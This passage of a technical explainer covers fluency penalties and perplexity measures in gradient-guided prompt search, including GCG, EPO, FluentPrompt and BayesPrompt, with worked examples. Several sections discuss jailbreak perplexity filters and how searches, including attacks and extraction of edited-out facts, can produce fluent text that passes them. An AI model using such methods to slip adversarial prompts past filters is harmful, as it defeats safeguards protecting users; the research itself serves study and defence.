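The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, affects the average too. Suppose two models give a sentence a total cross-entropy of 60 nats, but one splits it into 15 tokens and the other into 20. The first model's average is 4 nats per token, for a perplexity of about 55, while the second's is 3 nats, for a perplexity of about 20. Both models assign the sentence the same probability, but the second model's lower perplexity makes it look much more fluent. This especially affects rare names and languages that are uncommon in the training data, because tokenisers tend to break them into many pieces, and the later pieces are often easy to predict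 from the earlier ones.

Even with the same tokeniser, reference models differ in what they have learned. Thompson and colleagues found that larger reference models produced prompts that were easier for people to understand, but required more computation. Graham and colleagues list the dependence on one particular model among the weaknesses of cross-entropy, along with its bias towards generic sentences and repeated words. A search makes this dependence more serious because it tests thousands of strings and keeps those with low cross-entropy, so it will tend to find strings that the reference model wrongly scores as natural. Scoring the finished text with a different model is a simple check, although two models trained on similar data may share some errors.

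A mathematical result suggests that some errors of this kind are unavoidable. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a model of a certain broad type predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it predicts wrongly but with very low perplexity. Low perplexity therefore doesn't guarantee that a prediction is right. The paper is about using perplexity to choose between models, and its proof doesn't show that a search would find such sequences or that they would look like gibberish.

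### Windowed and n-gram perplexity

An average over a whole text can hide a bad stretch. Suppose a text has 40 natural tokens with an average of 3 nats, followed by 20 garbled ones with an average of 9. The average for the whole text is

(40 × 3 + 20 × 9) / 60 = 5 nats

This is a perplexity of 148, which is unremarkable for a short text. The garbled part alone has a perplexity of exp(9), or about 8,100. Windowed perplexity finds it by averaging over every run of w consecutive tokens and taking the highest result:

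PPL_w(t) = the maximum over i of exp(−(1/w) × [ln p(tᵢ | earlier tokens) + … + ln p(tᵢ₊w₋₁ | earlier tokens)])

A window of ten tokens can fit inside the garbled stretch, where its perplexity is about 8,100. A window of 40 tokens must include at least 20 natural ones, so its average is at most 6 nats and its perplexity at most about 400. Shorter windows are better at finding short bursts of gibberish, but their perplexity also rises more when natural text is surprising, such as when a rare surname appears next to a part number. A long text also contains many windows, so at least one is likely to have unusually high perplexity by chance. A filter that uses short windows therefore needs a higher threshold to avoid false alarms.

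N-gram perplexity replaces the neural reference model with a table of counts. To estimate the probability of token wₙ, an n-gram model looks only at the N − 1 tokens before it, here written S, and counts how often they were followed by wₙ in a large collection of text:

P(wₙ | S) = C(S, wₙ) / C(S)

C(S, wₙ) is the number of times the whole sequence occurs, and C(S) the number of times S occurs. For a window of W tokens, the perplexity is

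PPL_N = [1/P(w_N | S) × … × 1/P(w_W | S)]^(1/(W − N + 1))

Here S is the tokens just before the current one, so it changes from factor to factor. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of tokens, or bigrams, so N is 2. The counts come from a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, forum posts and code. Boreiko and colleagues added 1 to every count because a pair that never occurred would otherwise have zero probability and infinite perplexity.

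Boreiko and colleagues use a window of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs of adjacent tokens. If six of the pairs have a probability of 1 in 100 and the seventh 1 in a million, the product of the inverses is 10^18, and its seventh root, the perplexity, is about 370. The one very rare pair raises the perplexity from 100 to 370, still far below their limit of 38,276, which they chose so that 99.9% of natural text would pass. The limit is very lenient, since giving every token in their 32,000-token vocabulary the same probability would produce a perplexity of 32,000. A window therefore fails only if its tokens are, on average, less probable than under uniform random guessing.

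Counts are the same whichever model is under study, they are fast to look up, and anyone can see which pair made the perplexity high. They should also suit GCG's output, because Rakotonirina and colleagues found that most neighbouring tokens in GCG's garbled prompts never occur together in the Pile. Repetition is also less of a problem, because the pair "are carrot" has the same low count every time, while a neural model gives "carrots are carrot" a higher probability each time it recurs.

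A bigram model predicts each token from only the previous one. Every pair of adjacent words in "one of the end of the same as a lot of the" is common, but the whole is nonsense. Longer n-grams would capture more of the context, but most long sequences, including perfectly natural ones, don't occur even in a trillion tokens.

### How well perplexity agrees with readers

Graham and colleagues tested cross-entropy against human judgement in ContextBench, their benchmark of text-editing tasks. Five people rated the fluency of 80 sentences from the story task on a scale from 0 to 5. The sentences came in equal numbers from three versions of EPO and from OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o. The raters agreed closely, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with negative cross-entropy, where 1 would mean that both put the sentences in the same order.

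This strongly supports perplexity as a measure of fluency, but for a particular kind of text. The ratings ranged from incoherent to perfectly natural, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. The correlation doesn't show that cross-entropy can rank sentences that are all fairly fluent. Eighty examples from one task also provide little evidence about code, feature activation or longer prompts.

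ContextBench, the benchmark by Graham and colleagues, accepts only text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 nats, a range they chose to match human writing. They set the lower limit because very low values often indicate repetition. The range corresponds to a perplexity of 20 to about 8,100, so the upper limit is as high as the perplexity of the garbled stretch in the example above. The lower limit can exclude good text. The sentences about London and the rabbit in the table above score 2.67 and 2.86 nats, so both would be rejected, although ContextBench's models might score them differently.

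Macocco and colleagues, however, had a large language model rate fluency from 0 to 2 and found a rank correlation of 0 between its ratings and perplexity. The two results are compatible because the texts failed in different ways. A search that swaps tokens mostly spoils text by adding words that don't fit, which raises perplexity, while steering often made models repeat themselves, which lowered it. If bad text lies at both ends of the scale and good text in the middle, the correlation can be zero even though perplexity helps distinguish good text from bad. In addition, Graham and colleagues compared individual sentences, while Macocco and colleagues compared 48 averages, each for one combination of model and method.

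In fluent text optimisation, perplexity is most reliable at separating ordinary text from the output of an unregularised search. It becomes less reliable as the fluency weight rises, because a strong penalty pushes the search towards text with very low perplexity, which may be repetitive or full of stock phrases.

### Alternatives to perplexity

The best predictor of fluency in Macocco and colleagues' study was a much simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which had a correlation of 0.81 with the ratings. The correlation is partly due to the instructions for the rating model, which named repetition as an example of unnatural text. The measure would be useless against GCG, because a list of twelve unrelated words contains no repetition and gets a perfect score. It could still be a useful addition to perplexity, because it detects repetition that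 perplexity misses, while perplexity detects strings of unrelated words.

Another approach is to correct the probability for length and word frequency. The best-known score of this kind is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

SLOR(s) = [ln P_model(s) − ln P_frequency(s)] / |s|

P_frequency is the product of the words' overall frequencies, and |s| is the length of the sentence. The score measures how much more probable the words are in this context than in general. Suppose a rare name has a log-frequency of −15 and the model gives it a log-probability of −9 in a certain sentence. It contributes +6, while a common word with values of −5 and −3 contributes only +2, so the name no longer counts against the sentence. But the correction rewards repetition even more, because a rare word scores highest when repetition has made it predictable. If "carrot" has a log-frequency of −12 and a log-probability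 of −0.1, it contributes +11.9 each time.

The evidence for SLOR is mixed. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes earlier work by Lau and colleagues, who collected native speakers' ratings of how acceptable sentences sounded and found that SLOR matched those ratings best. For later models, PenLP, a score that corrects for length, did better. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) reports that SLOR performed poorly with that study's language models. In Hu and colleagues' tests, SLOR and the plain average were the two best scores, but neither separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences well.

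Acceptability classifiers learn from examples of acceptable and unacceptable sentences instead of inferring acceptability from probability. This seems closer to human judgement, since acceptability depends more consistently on grammatical rules than on word frequency, according to research on Danish reviewed in *DaLA* (2025). But in *RuCoLA* (2022), a study of Russian, human annotators outperformed the models at every sentence length, and the models had particular trouble with grammatical agreement and with the objects and cases that verbs require. A classifier trained on ordinary mistakes may also be unreliable on optimised gibberish, which looks like neither good writing nor a typical error.

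A language model's own activations may provide a similar measure. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, averaged the activations for grammatical sentences and for ungrammatical ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. How far a new sentence lies along this direction indicates whether it is grammatical. The method worked across many grammatical rules and 25 models, and to some extent across languages, and neither plausibility nor other properties of the sentences fully explained the results. However, the direction is a feature like any other, so a search that can maximise a feature with gibberish could presumably also find gibberish that scores as grammatical.

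Researchers can also prompt a language model to rate fluency directly. To check their rating model, Macocco and colleagues rated about 1,200 texts themselves. Their fluency scores matched the model's in roughly 85% of cases and differed by the maximum of two points for only 15 texts. This method can detect repetition and awkward phrasing that perplexity misses, but the scores depend on the prompt and the model used.

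Different measures can also disagree about which method is better. *SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods of rewriting documents to raise their position in search results, using 32 examples from each. The paper's own method had a slightly lower fluency rating from GPT-4o-mini (3.77 against 3.81 out of 5) and a slightly higher perplexity (61.3 against 58.1), but fewer grammatical errors (127 against 138). With differences this small and so few examples, none of the three measures shows that either method produces more natural text.

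Asking people to rate a text is the most direct test of whether they find it natural, provided the question is clear. Graham and colleagues asked about linguistic fluency, so a high rating in their study doesn't mean that a sentence made sense in its story. Human rating is hard to scale, though. With the settings Thompson and colleagues used, one run of EPO tests 256 candidate prompts in each of 300 steps, or 76,800 in total. People can't rate that many, and rating them with a large model would take a lot of compute. So in practice perplexity guides the search, and the slower measures are best kept for the few strings the search returns.

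## Adding a fluency penalty to the search

At each step, a gradient-guided search decides which tokens to shortlist and which of the resulting strings to keep. Perplexity can guide the search properly only if it affects both decisions. The usual method is to replace the target score f(t) with the penalised objective L(t) = f(t) − λ × H(t) in both.

### In the shortlist and in the final choice

The estimated effect of a swap on L is its estimated effect on f minus λ times its estimated effect on H. Suppose the gradient predicts that "exemplar" would raise f by 1.2 and the cross-entropy by 2 nats, while "sample" would raise f by 0.5 and the cross-entropy by 0.1. Without a penalty, "exemplar" ranks higher. At λ = 0.5, the estimate for "exemplar" falls to 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2 and the estimate for "sample" falls to 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, so "sample" ranks higher.

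The estimate for H has two parts, because every token has two roles. As Zhou and Ou point out in *BayesPO* (2026), the model predicts a token from the ones before it and then uses it as context for predicting the ones after it. If x(i, v) is the one-hot entry for vocabulary item v at position i, the token's own term in the cross-entropy is

−(1/n) × Σᵥ x(i, v) × ln p(v | earlier tokens)

This term is linear in the one-hot entries, so its derivative gives the exact change in the term when a token is swapped. The gradient only estimates the swap's effect on later tokens, as it does for the effect on f. It is therefore a reliable guide to whether a token fits the words before it, but not to whether it fits the words after it.

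The search then runs the model on each candidate and keeps the string with the highest true value of L. If the model under study is also the reference model, the same run gives both f and H, so the penalty adds little computation.

Using the penalty in only one of the two decisions would work less well. If only the final choice included it, tokens would be shortlisted without regard to fluency, and most batches would contain no natural candidate. If only the shortlist included it, the search would still choose the candidate with the highest target score, however strange the string. Thompson and colleagues found that short shortlists made the search converge faster but on much less fluent prompts. They shortlisted 512 tokens per position when studying neurons, compared with 32 in their work on attacks.

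### Why λ has no universal value

The fluency weight λ sets how many units of target score offset one nat of cross-entropy, so it depends on the units of the score. If the score f is a probability, it ranges from 0 to 1, and at λ = 1 a single nat counts as much as the whole difference between certain failure and certain success. If f is an activation that reaches 50 on ordinary text, the same weight has little effect. Multiplying f by ten requires a λ ten times as large to select the same strings.

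This makes it hard to reuse a weight even within one model. Cardoso and colleagues found that the highest activations from ordinary text vary across features of Gemma 2 2B and are typically much larger in later layers. A weight that is strict for a feature in an early layer may therefore be lenient for one near the output.

Length also matters, because H is an average over tokens. An odd token that adds 9 nats raises the penalty by 9/12 × λ = 0.75λ in a string of 12 tokens, but by only 0.09λ in a string of 100. Some methods penalise the total instead, so an odd token adds the same amount at any length, but every additional token increases the penalty. Comparing weights between the two kinds of method requires multiplying or dividing by the number of tokens.

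Even with the units fixed, the right weight depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know what a neuron responds to may accept a misspelling, while someone explaining a classifier's output may need a complete sentence. Thompson and colleagues found no reliable rule for choosing the weight λ in advance, so they designed EPO to search at several weights so that one can be chosen afterwards.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation step by step

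EPO keeps a population of prompts in numbered slots, each with its own fluency weight. With the settings Thompson and colleagues used, it works as follows:

1. Fill eight slots with prompts of 12 random tokens. The slots' weights run from 0.1 to 10, each about 1.9 times the one before.
2. For each prompt, compute the gradient of the penalised objective and shortlist the 512 best tokens at every position.
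3. Make 32 children of each prompt. Each child replaces the token at one random position with a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 256 children to get their target scores and cross-entropies.
5. For each slot, select the child with the highest L at that slot's weight, whichever prompt it came from.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been 300 rounds, with a restart every 30.

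With one slot and a weight of zero, this procedure is GCG. The additional weights add almost no computation at the selection stage, because f and H don't depend on λ. Once the model has computed both values for a child, comparing it at eight weights takes only simple arithmetic.

Selecting from the whole pool allows a discovery in one slot to benefit another. For example, a child of the most fluent prompt may score highest at a low weight and take over the slot for that weight. The same child can also win several slots. When Thompson and colleagues prohibited such duplicates, the search performed substantially worse. But the population can become minor variations on one prompt. Cardoso and colleagues partly attribute EPO's lower activations to this in their comparison with several independent GCG searches.

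Restarts are meant to keep the search from getting stuck. At each restart, EPO draws a random weight between 0.667 and 6, keeps only the prompt that is best at that weight, and discards the rest. This immediately makes the frontier, the set of strings that no other found string beats on both score and perplexity, much worse. But within ten rounds it is usually better than before at every level of fluency. The range of restart weights also excludes the low values at which the best prompt tends to be gibberish, so the search regularly starts again from fairly fluent text.

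### The "dog" frontier

In one test, Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that would make Pythia-12B predict "dog" as the next token. The target score was the logit for "dog" minus the highest logit for any other token. A logit is the model's raw score for a token before it is converted to a probability, and the difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A score of 0 means that "dog" and its strongest competitor are equally likely, and a score of 1.13 means that "dog" is about three times as likely as that competitor.

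The search rejected any prompt containing "dog", because otherwise it often just repeated the word. Two runs produced a frontier of seven strings. The table gives the cross-entropy of each string and the value of L at five fluency weights. The highest value at each weight is in bold.

| Perplexity | H (nats) | λ = 0 (score) | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18,840 | 9.84 | **4.62** | 3.64 | −0.30 | −5.22 | −24.91 |
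| 6,718 | 8.81 | 4.57 | **3.69** | 0.16 | −4.24 | −21.87 |
| 341 | 5.83 | 3.59 | 3.01 | **0.67** | −2.24 | −13.91 |
| 208 | 5.34 | 3.24 | 2.71 | 0.57 | **−2.10** | −12.77 |
| 94 | 4.54 | 1.13 | 0.68 | −1.14 | −3.41 | **−12.50** |
| 91 | 4.51 | 0.97 | 0.52 | −1.29 | −3.54 | −12.57 |
| 72 | 4.28 | −1.58 | −2.01 | −3.72 | −5.86 | −14.41 |

For example, at λ = 0.5 the string with a perplexity of 341 gets 3.59 − 0.5 × 5.83 = 0.67, while the one with a perplexity of 6,718 gets 4.57 − 0.5 × 8.81 = 0.16. The weights 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 3 select five different strings, and each increase in the weight costs some of the score:

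- From 0 to 0.1, the score falls by 0.05. "Dog" goes from about 101 times as likely as its strongest competitor to about 97 times, and the perplexity falls by almost two thirds.
- From 0.1 to 0.5, the score falls by 0.98, to about 36 times as likely. The perplexity falls from 6,718 to 341, a factor of 20.
- From 0.5 to 1, the score falls by 0.35, to about 26 times as likely, and the perplexity falls from 341 to 208.
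- From 1 to 3, the score falls by 2.11, to about 3 times as likely, and the perplexity falls from 208 to 94.

Dividing each loss of score by the nats saved gives losses of 0.05, 0.33, 0.71 and 2.7 per nat. Neighbouring strings tie when the weight λ equals one of these values. Any λ between 0.33 and 0.71 selects the string with a perplexity of 341, so the exact weight matters less than its rough size. The string with a perplexity of 91 is selected between about 5.1 and 10.9. A higher λ selects the last string, after which "dog" is no longer the most likely next token.

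Perplexity is easiest to reduce at first. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 lowers it by a factor of 55, and "dog" remains by far the most likely continuation. But the result still isn't a sentence. At a perplexity of 208, the prompt reads "canine not running is shown by 1. >The", like a damaged piece of a web page, although its cross-entropy is well within the normal range for 12 tokens of the Pile. The prompt resembles prose only at a perplexity of 94, where it reads "animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your", and even this begins with the French word for "animals".

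### What a weighted sum can miss

Each of the seven strings has the highest L at some fluency weight, but a frontier can include strings that never do. Suppose the string with a perplexity of 208 had scored 2.5 instead of 3.24. It would still be on the frontier, because every string with a higher score would have a higher perplexity. At λ = 1.9, however, its L would be about −7.64, compared with about −7.5 for both its neighbours, whose perplexities are 341 and 94. No weight would select it, because the higher-scoring neighbour would have a higher L at lower weights and the more fluent neighbour would at higher weights.

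In a plot of score against cross-entropy, such a string lies below the straight line connecting its neighbours. A weighted sum finds only strings on the outer edge of the set, where a straight line can touch the set without crossing it. A perplexity limit can also select strings below that edge. With a limit of 250, the search would reject the string with a perplexity of 341 and choose the best remaining string, which has a score of 2.5.

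If the achievable combinations formed a convex set, with no dents in its edge, varying the weights would be enough to find every optimal one. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) proves this for rules that decide when to accept one model's answer and when to query a second model. Every optimal combination of cost and error in that setting is the best choice at some weight. Individual strings are separate points, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them. All seven "dog" strings do win at some weight, but perhaps partly because EPO generates new strings only from those that win at some slot's weight.

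In *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints*, Kumar, Malmi and colleagues (2021) argued for replacing fixed weights with limits. They wanted a model's translations and rewritten sentences to meet requirements such as formality or similarity to the original. In their translation example, every fixed weighting they tried improved only one of the two objectives. Differences in scale made the problem worse, because objectives with small values barely affected the sum.

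Their method adjusts the weights during the search. Applied to a limit c on cross-entropy, the rule would be

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (H(t) − c))

Here η sets how fast the weight adjusts. The weight rises while the text exceeds the limit and falls back towards zero once the text complies. Kumar and colleagues added a damping term because the search otherwise tends to swing back and forth across the limit. The user has to choose a limit rather than a weight, and the limit is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the constrained quantity.

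Zhao, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Prompt Optimization*, used neither weights nor limits. They trained a small language model to write five-token prompts for text classification, with two objectives, accuracy and grammatical acceptability. For each pair of prompts, training favoured one only if it was at least as good on both objectives. Otherwise, it kept the two about equally likely. They then measured how much of the accuracy–acceptability plot the resulting prompts covered, counting every combination of scores that at least one prompt matched or beat. The better of their two versions covered an area of 48.2 on a set of Yahoo questions and 83.0 on film reviews, compared with 39.8 and 76.5 when they trained on the sum of the two objectives.

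The difference was greater when they trained with perplexity instead of the acceptability score but still tested on acceptability. The results on Yahoo fell to 35.5 and 21.2. Rescaling an objective changes the sum but not how two prompts rank on that objective. However, the sum in this experiment used a single fixed weighting. EPO uses eight, so EPO would probably cover more of the frontier.

### The penalty as a probability distribution

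The penalised objective also has a probabilistic reading, which gives λ a meaning and suggests a different way to search. Instead of looking for one string, suppose we look for a distribution q over strings that has a high expected score but stays close to the distribution p of a language model:

J(q) = Σₜ q(t) f(t) − β Σₜ q(t) ln [q(t) / p(t)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the language model, and β sets how much it counts. Since f(t) equals β ln exp(f(t)/β), the two sums combine into one:

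J(q) = −β Σₜ q(t) ln [q(t) / (p(t) exp(f(t)/β))]

The denominator isn't a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to 1. Let Z be its sum over all strings, and define

q*(t) = p(t) exp(f(t)/β) / Z

Substituting this gives

J(q) = β ln Z − β Σₜ q(t) ln [q(t) / q*(t)]

The first term doesn't depend on q. The remaining sum is the divergence between q and q*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The best distribution is therefore q*, which gives each string t a probability proportional to p(t) exp(f(t)/β).

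*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives this result for training a language model with rewards. In Bayesian terms, p is the prior, the factor exp(f(t)/β) is the evidence, and q* is the posterior. Without the divergence term, as in an unregularised search, the best distribution would put all its probability on the highest-scoring string, or share it among several that tie.

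The link to the fluency penalty comes from taking logarithms. For a string of n tokens, ln p(t) = −n × H(t), so

β ln q*(t) = f(t) − βn × H(t) − β ln Z

Apart from the constant at the end, this is the penalised objective with λ = βn. For strings of a fixed length, maximising L therefore means searching for the most probable string under the posterior.

A peak can be very different from a typical sample. Suppose one string has a relative probability of 5, and a thousand others have 1 each. The first string is the peak, but a sampler returns it only 5 times in 1,005, or about 0.5% of the time. That string may rank first because it repeats a phrase that is extremely predictable under the reference model. A penalised search that succeeds will then return the repetitive string, while a sampler will nearly always return something else. Korbak and colleagues note a similar problem in tasks such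 as translation, where the most probable output is often poor.

Sampling also keeps strings that score slightly below the best. For the 12-token "dog" prompts, λ = 1 corresponds to β = 1/12. The string with a perplexity of 208 scores 0.146 better on the penalised objective than the one with 341, so it is exp(12 × 0.146), or about 6, times as probable. A sampler would therefore return the second string about one sixth as often as the first, whereas a search for the peak would discard it.

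If f is the log-probability of an observed output, Bayes' rule sets β to 1, and the posterior shows which prompts probably came before that output. That may not be what the user wants. For a prompt of 12 tokens, β = 1 means λ = 12, because the prior covers 12 tokens and the evidence perhaps only one. At that weight, the string selected from the "dog" frontier has a perplexity of 72 and doesn't make "dog" the most likely next token. The comparison is approximate because the score there is a difference of logits, but it shows that the probabilistic interpretation explains λ without giving the right value for every purpose.

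### FluentPrompt: noise and a fluency term

Shi, Han and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of a fluency term for prompts in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*. They wanted a variety of readable prompts that would help GPT-2 Large classify text, so that they could study what effective prompts had in common. Their method, FluentPrompt, changes the prompt's embeddings instead of testing token swaps. At each step it moves the embeddings in the direction that should improve a weighted sum of classification and fluency, adds random noise, and replaces each result with the nearest real token's embedding. The next gradient is therefore always computed on real text. The noise decreases over time, so the search explores widely at first and then settles.

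Shi and colleagues compared FluentPrompt with a version of AutoPrompt that they built from their own method by removing the noise and the fluency term. The table gives the accuracy of the best five-token prompt they list for each method and task:

| Task | No prompt | AutoPrompt version | Its perplexity | FluentPrompt | Its perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 66.5% | 87.6% | over 1,000,000 | 87.5% | 13.1 |
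| Product reviews | 75.8% | 82.2% | over 1,000,000 | 83.1% | 5.1 |
| News topics | 49.7% | 69.3% | over 100,000 | 71.1% | 281 |

These examples suggest that prompts can be made natural with almost no loss of accuracy. The film prompt mentions Kubrick and *The Shining*, while AutoPrompt's version is a string of fragments. But the prompts are not instructions. The product prompt is just the word "scathing", a full stop, two line breaks and a quotation mark. FluentPrompt's fluency term leaves out the probability of the first token, so it doesn't penalise an unexpected opening word in itself. Shi and colleagues found that effective prompts tended to be related to the topic and to offset the model's bias towards particular labels. A negative word before a review, for example, may counteract a bias towards "positive".

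The average prompt is much less fluent than the examples. For ten-token prompts, the fluency term reduced average cross-entropy on film reviews from 13.75 to 9.86 nats, a large improvement but still a perplexity of about 19,000. Average accuracy rose from 87.6% to 88.9% on film reviews, from 75.3% to 86.4% on product reviews and from 74.6% to 76.4% on news. Shi and colleagues reported the best of the five positive fluency weights they tried, which favours the penalised version, but this probably doesn't explain the 11-point gain on product reviews.

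The best weight was 0.003, the smallest of the five. It applied to the total cross-entropy of ten tokens, so it is equivalent to a weight of roughly 0.03 on the average, which is below the range EPO uses. Removing the noise barely changed accuracy but made the prompts less varied.

### BayesPrompt: sampling from the posterior

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, give a statistical explanation for gibberish. Finding a prompt that makes a given answer likely is an ill-posed problem, meaning that the data don't determine a unique, stable solution. Many unrelated strings can make "Roger Federer" a likely answer, for example. They add the missing information as a prior, so the search minimises

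−ln P(answer | prompt) − ln P(prompt)

This is the penalised objective with β = 1. But a better objective doesn't guarantee that a search will find the best string, as the evil twins task showed.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues therefore also changed the search. They first trained a copy of the model on reversed text so that it could write a question backwards from an answer, which provides a readable starting prompt. A sampler then proposes small random edits, of which 60% replace one or two tokens, 20% insert a token, and 20% delete one. New tokens come from a language model's predictions.

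The sampler uses the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which accepts a proposed prompt t′ in place of the current prompt t with probability

min(1, [π(t′) × Q(t | t′)] / [π(t) × Q(t′ | t)])

Here π(t) is the probability of the prompt and answer together, and Q(t′ | t) is the chance of proposing t′ from t. If the proposed prompt is half as probable as the current one, and the edit is equally likely in both directions, the sampler accepts it half the time. Accepting some less probable prompts lets the sampler leave a local optimum, and after enough steps it visits prompts in proportion to their posterior probability.

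The experiment used 371 question-and-answer pairs and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. It compared the sampler with GCG, with GCG using the same prior as a penalty, and with PEZ, a method that optimises embeddings and rounds them to real tokens. Unpenalised GCG often made the answers more probable than the original questions did, but its prompts were gibberish. The sampler made the answers slightly less probable than the original questions did, and its prompts were the most fluent. A language model judged which of the four prompts would most naturally elicit the answer, choosing the sampler's in 329 cases, PEZ's in 23, unpenalised GCG's in 13 and penalised GCG's in 6.

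That comparison gives the sampler a large advantage, because it started from a readable question while the other methods started from random tokens. When penalised GCG also started from the reverse model's question, its text became much more fluent, and it came close to the sampler on both measures. The objective had not changed, so much of the gibberish came from the starting point and the difficulty of the search. The sampler was still slightly better, but the experiment supports using a good starting point much more strongly than it supports sampling.

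More of the sampled prompts are readable than correct. For the answer "Sebastian Vettel", the original question was about the winner of a 2018 race, but the sampler produced "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century". For a question about the two sides in the First World War, it produced "was the and fought in ww1 together too?", and the model answered "France". A prior makes a prompt more plausible as text, but it doesn't recover information missing from the answer.

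Zhou and Ou's BayesPO samples from a similar posterior but returns only the most probable prompt it visits. It runs several samplers at different temperatures and lets them exchange prompts. A sampler at a higher temperature is more likely to accept a less probable prompt, which helps the search escape local optima. The temperature scales the whole objective, so unlike EPO's fluency weights, it doesn't change which prompt is best.

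On 24 instruction tasks, BayesPO started with prompts written by a language model and raised average accuracy from 60.04% to 63.23%. But on some tasks accuracy fell even though the objective improved, because the search overfitted a very small set of examples. The prior doesn't prevent this. The objective sums the log-probabilities of all the example outputs but includes the prior only once, so each new example reduces the relative influence of fluency.

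### Penalties that start late or apply above a threshold

A penalty doesn't have to be constant. Cardoso and colleagues' method, ADAPT, increases it during the search along an S-shaped curve:

λₜ = λ_max / (1 + exp(−s × (t − t_mid)))

Here t is the step, t_mid is the step at which the weight rises fastest, and s sets how steeply it rises. ADAPT ran for 25 steps with a maximum weight of 3. If s were 0.5 and t_mid were 15, the weight would be 0.02 at step 5, 1.5 at step 15 and 2.98 at step 25. The search could then find a strongly activating pattern before the penalty had much effect.

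ADAPT can also exempt text that is already fluent enough. With a threshold τ, the objective becomes

f(t) − λₜ × max(0, H(t) − τ)

Among the "dog" strings, the ordinary penalty at λ = 3 selects the one with a perplexity of 94 and a score of 1.13. With a threshold of 5.5 nats (a perplexity of about 245), the string with a perplexity of 208 incurs no penalty and keeps its score of 3.24. The string at 341 incurs a penalty of 3 × 0.33, which reduces its score from 3.59 to 2.59. The thresholded penalty therefore selects the string at 208, which has a much higher score than the string at 94.

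Below the threshold, the search gains nothing from making text more predictable, so it is less likely to drift into repetition and stock phrases. As λ increases, the result approaches that of a fixed perplexity limit, and the search can likewise select frontier strings that no weighted sum would choose. But when every candidate is above the threshold, the penalty still favours the more fluent ones, whereas a strict limit would reject them all.

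The case for starting the penalty late rests partly on an experiment with constant penalties. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG on 50 mostly difficult features with weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9, to test whether a penalty might help the search avoid local optima. It didn't, and higher weights led to lower activations across the whole set. Three raters also judged how easy the prompts for 60 features were to interpret, on a five-point scale, and a weight of 1 made no significant difference to GCG's ratings. ADAPT's prompts were rated higher, but this doesn't show that its penalty schedule helped, because ADAPT also starts from better prompts and uses the model's own predictions for half its swaps.

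Kumar and colleagues used the opposite order, starting with limits on style and similarity so loose that only fluency affected the search, then tightening them between steps 40 and 80 of 100. In early experiments without this schedule, the text quickly met the limits but became disfluent. The difference may come from the tasks. A sentence can be formal in many ways, so a search can start with fluent text and still find a solution nearby. But some features respond to only one or a few tokens, which a search that has to stay fluent from the start may never test.

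## Restricting the search to fluent candidates

A penalty discourages unusual wording, but a large enough gain in the target score can always outweigh it. The alternative is to restrict the search to a set of acceptable strings, so that no gain in score can justify a string outside the set. The guarantee depends on the rule used, because some methods test the whole string while others only control where each new token comes from.

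### Rejecting strings above a perplexity limit

The simplest rule is to discard every candidate whose perplexity exceeds a fixed limit and keep the highest-scoring one that remains. Every string the search returns is then within the limit under the reference model, though it may still be repetitive or meaningless. The search has to start from text that already passes, because a string of random tokens is usually so far above a useful limit that no single swap can bring it below. Rejection also wastes computation, because most of GCG's batches may contain no swap that keeps the text natural enough to pass a strict limit.

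Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, measured what rejection can cost when the task is to mislead a classifier. They started from TextFooler, an earlier method that replaces words with synonyms, and added a filter that used GPT-2's perplexity to discard synonyms that didn't fit the context. They compared both versions with two methods that take replacements from a language model: their own, CLARE, and BERT-Attack, which Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) describe in *BERT-ATTACK*. The table gives the results on Yelp reviews, which had an average perplexity of 51.5 before any changes:

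| Method | Attack success rate | Perplexity | Added grammar errors per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 77.0% | 163.3 | 1.23 |
| TextFooler with perplexity filter | 34.0% | 90.0 | 1.21 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.8% | 90.8 | 0.27 |
| CLARE | 79.7% | 83.5 | 0.25 |

The filter more than halved the success rate and barely changed the number of grammar errors. CLARE reached a lower perplexity with no loss of success. Part of its advantage comes from having more candidates, since the filter shortens TextFooler's list of synonyms, while CLARE draws on a whole vocabulary and can also change the length of the text. A filter applied to a larger pool would probably lower the success rate less. But a filter can only remove candidates, so it helps only if the pool already contains fluent ones that score well.

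A search can also apply a hard rule to properties other than perplexity. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) uses GCG to find a prefix that makes a model return facts that someone had edited out of it. The search keeps only token strings that stay the same when converted to text and back. If a search without this rule chose the tokens "exam" and "ple", a person would type "example". The tokeniser may read that as a single token, so the model would receive a different input from the one the search tested. The rule ensures that typing the prefix produces the same tokens, but the prefix can still be gibberish.

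### Drawing replacements from a language model's predictions

A search can use a language model to propose suitable swaps, rather than generating mostly unsuitable ones and rejecting them. In a logit-swap, the search picks a position, computes the model's probabilities for the token there given the preceding text, and samples a replacement from them. It then uses the target score to choose which sampled swaps to keep.

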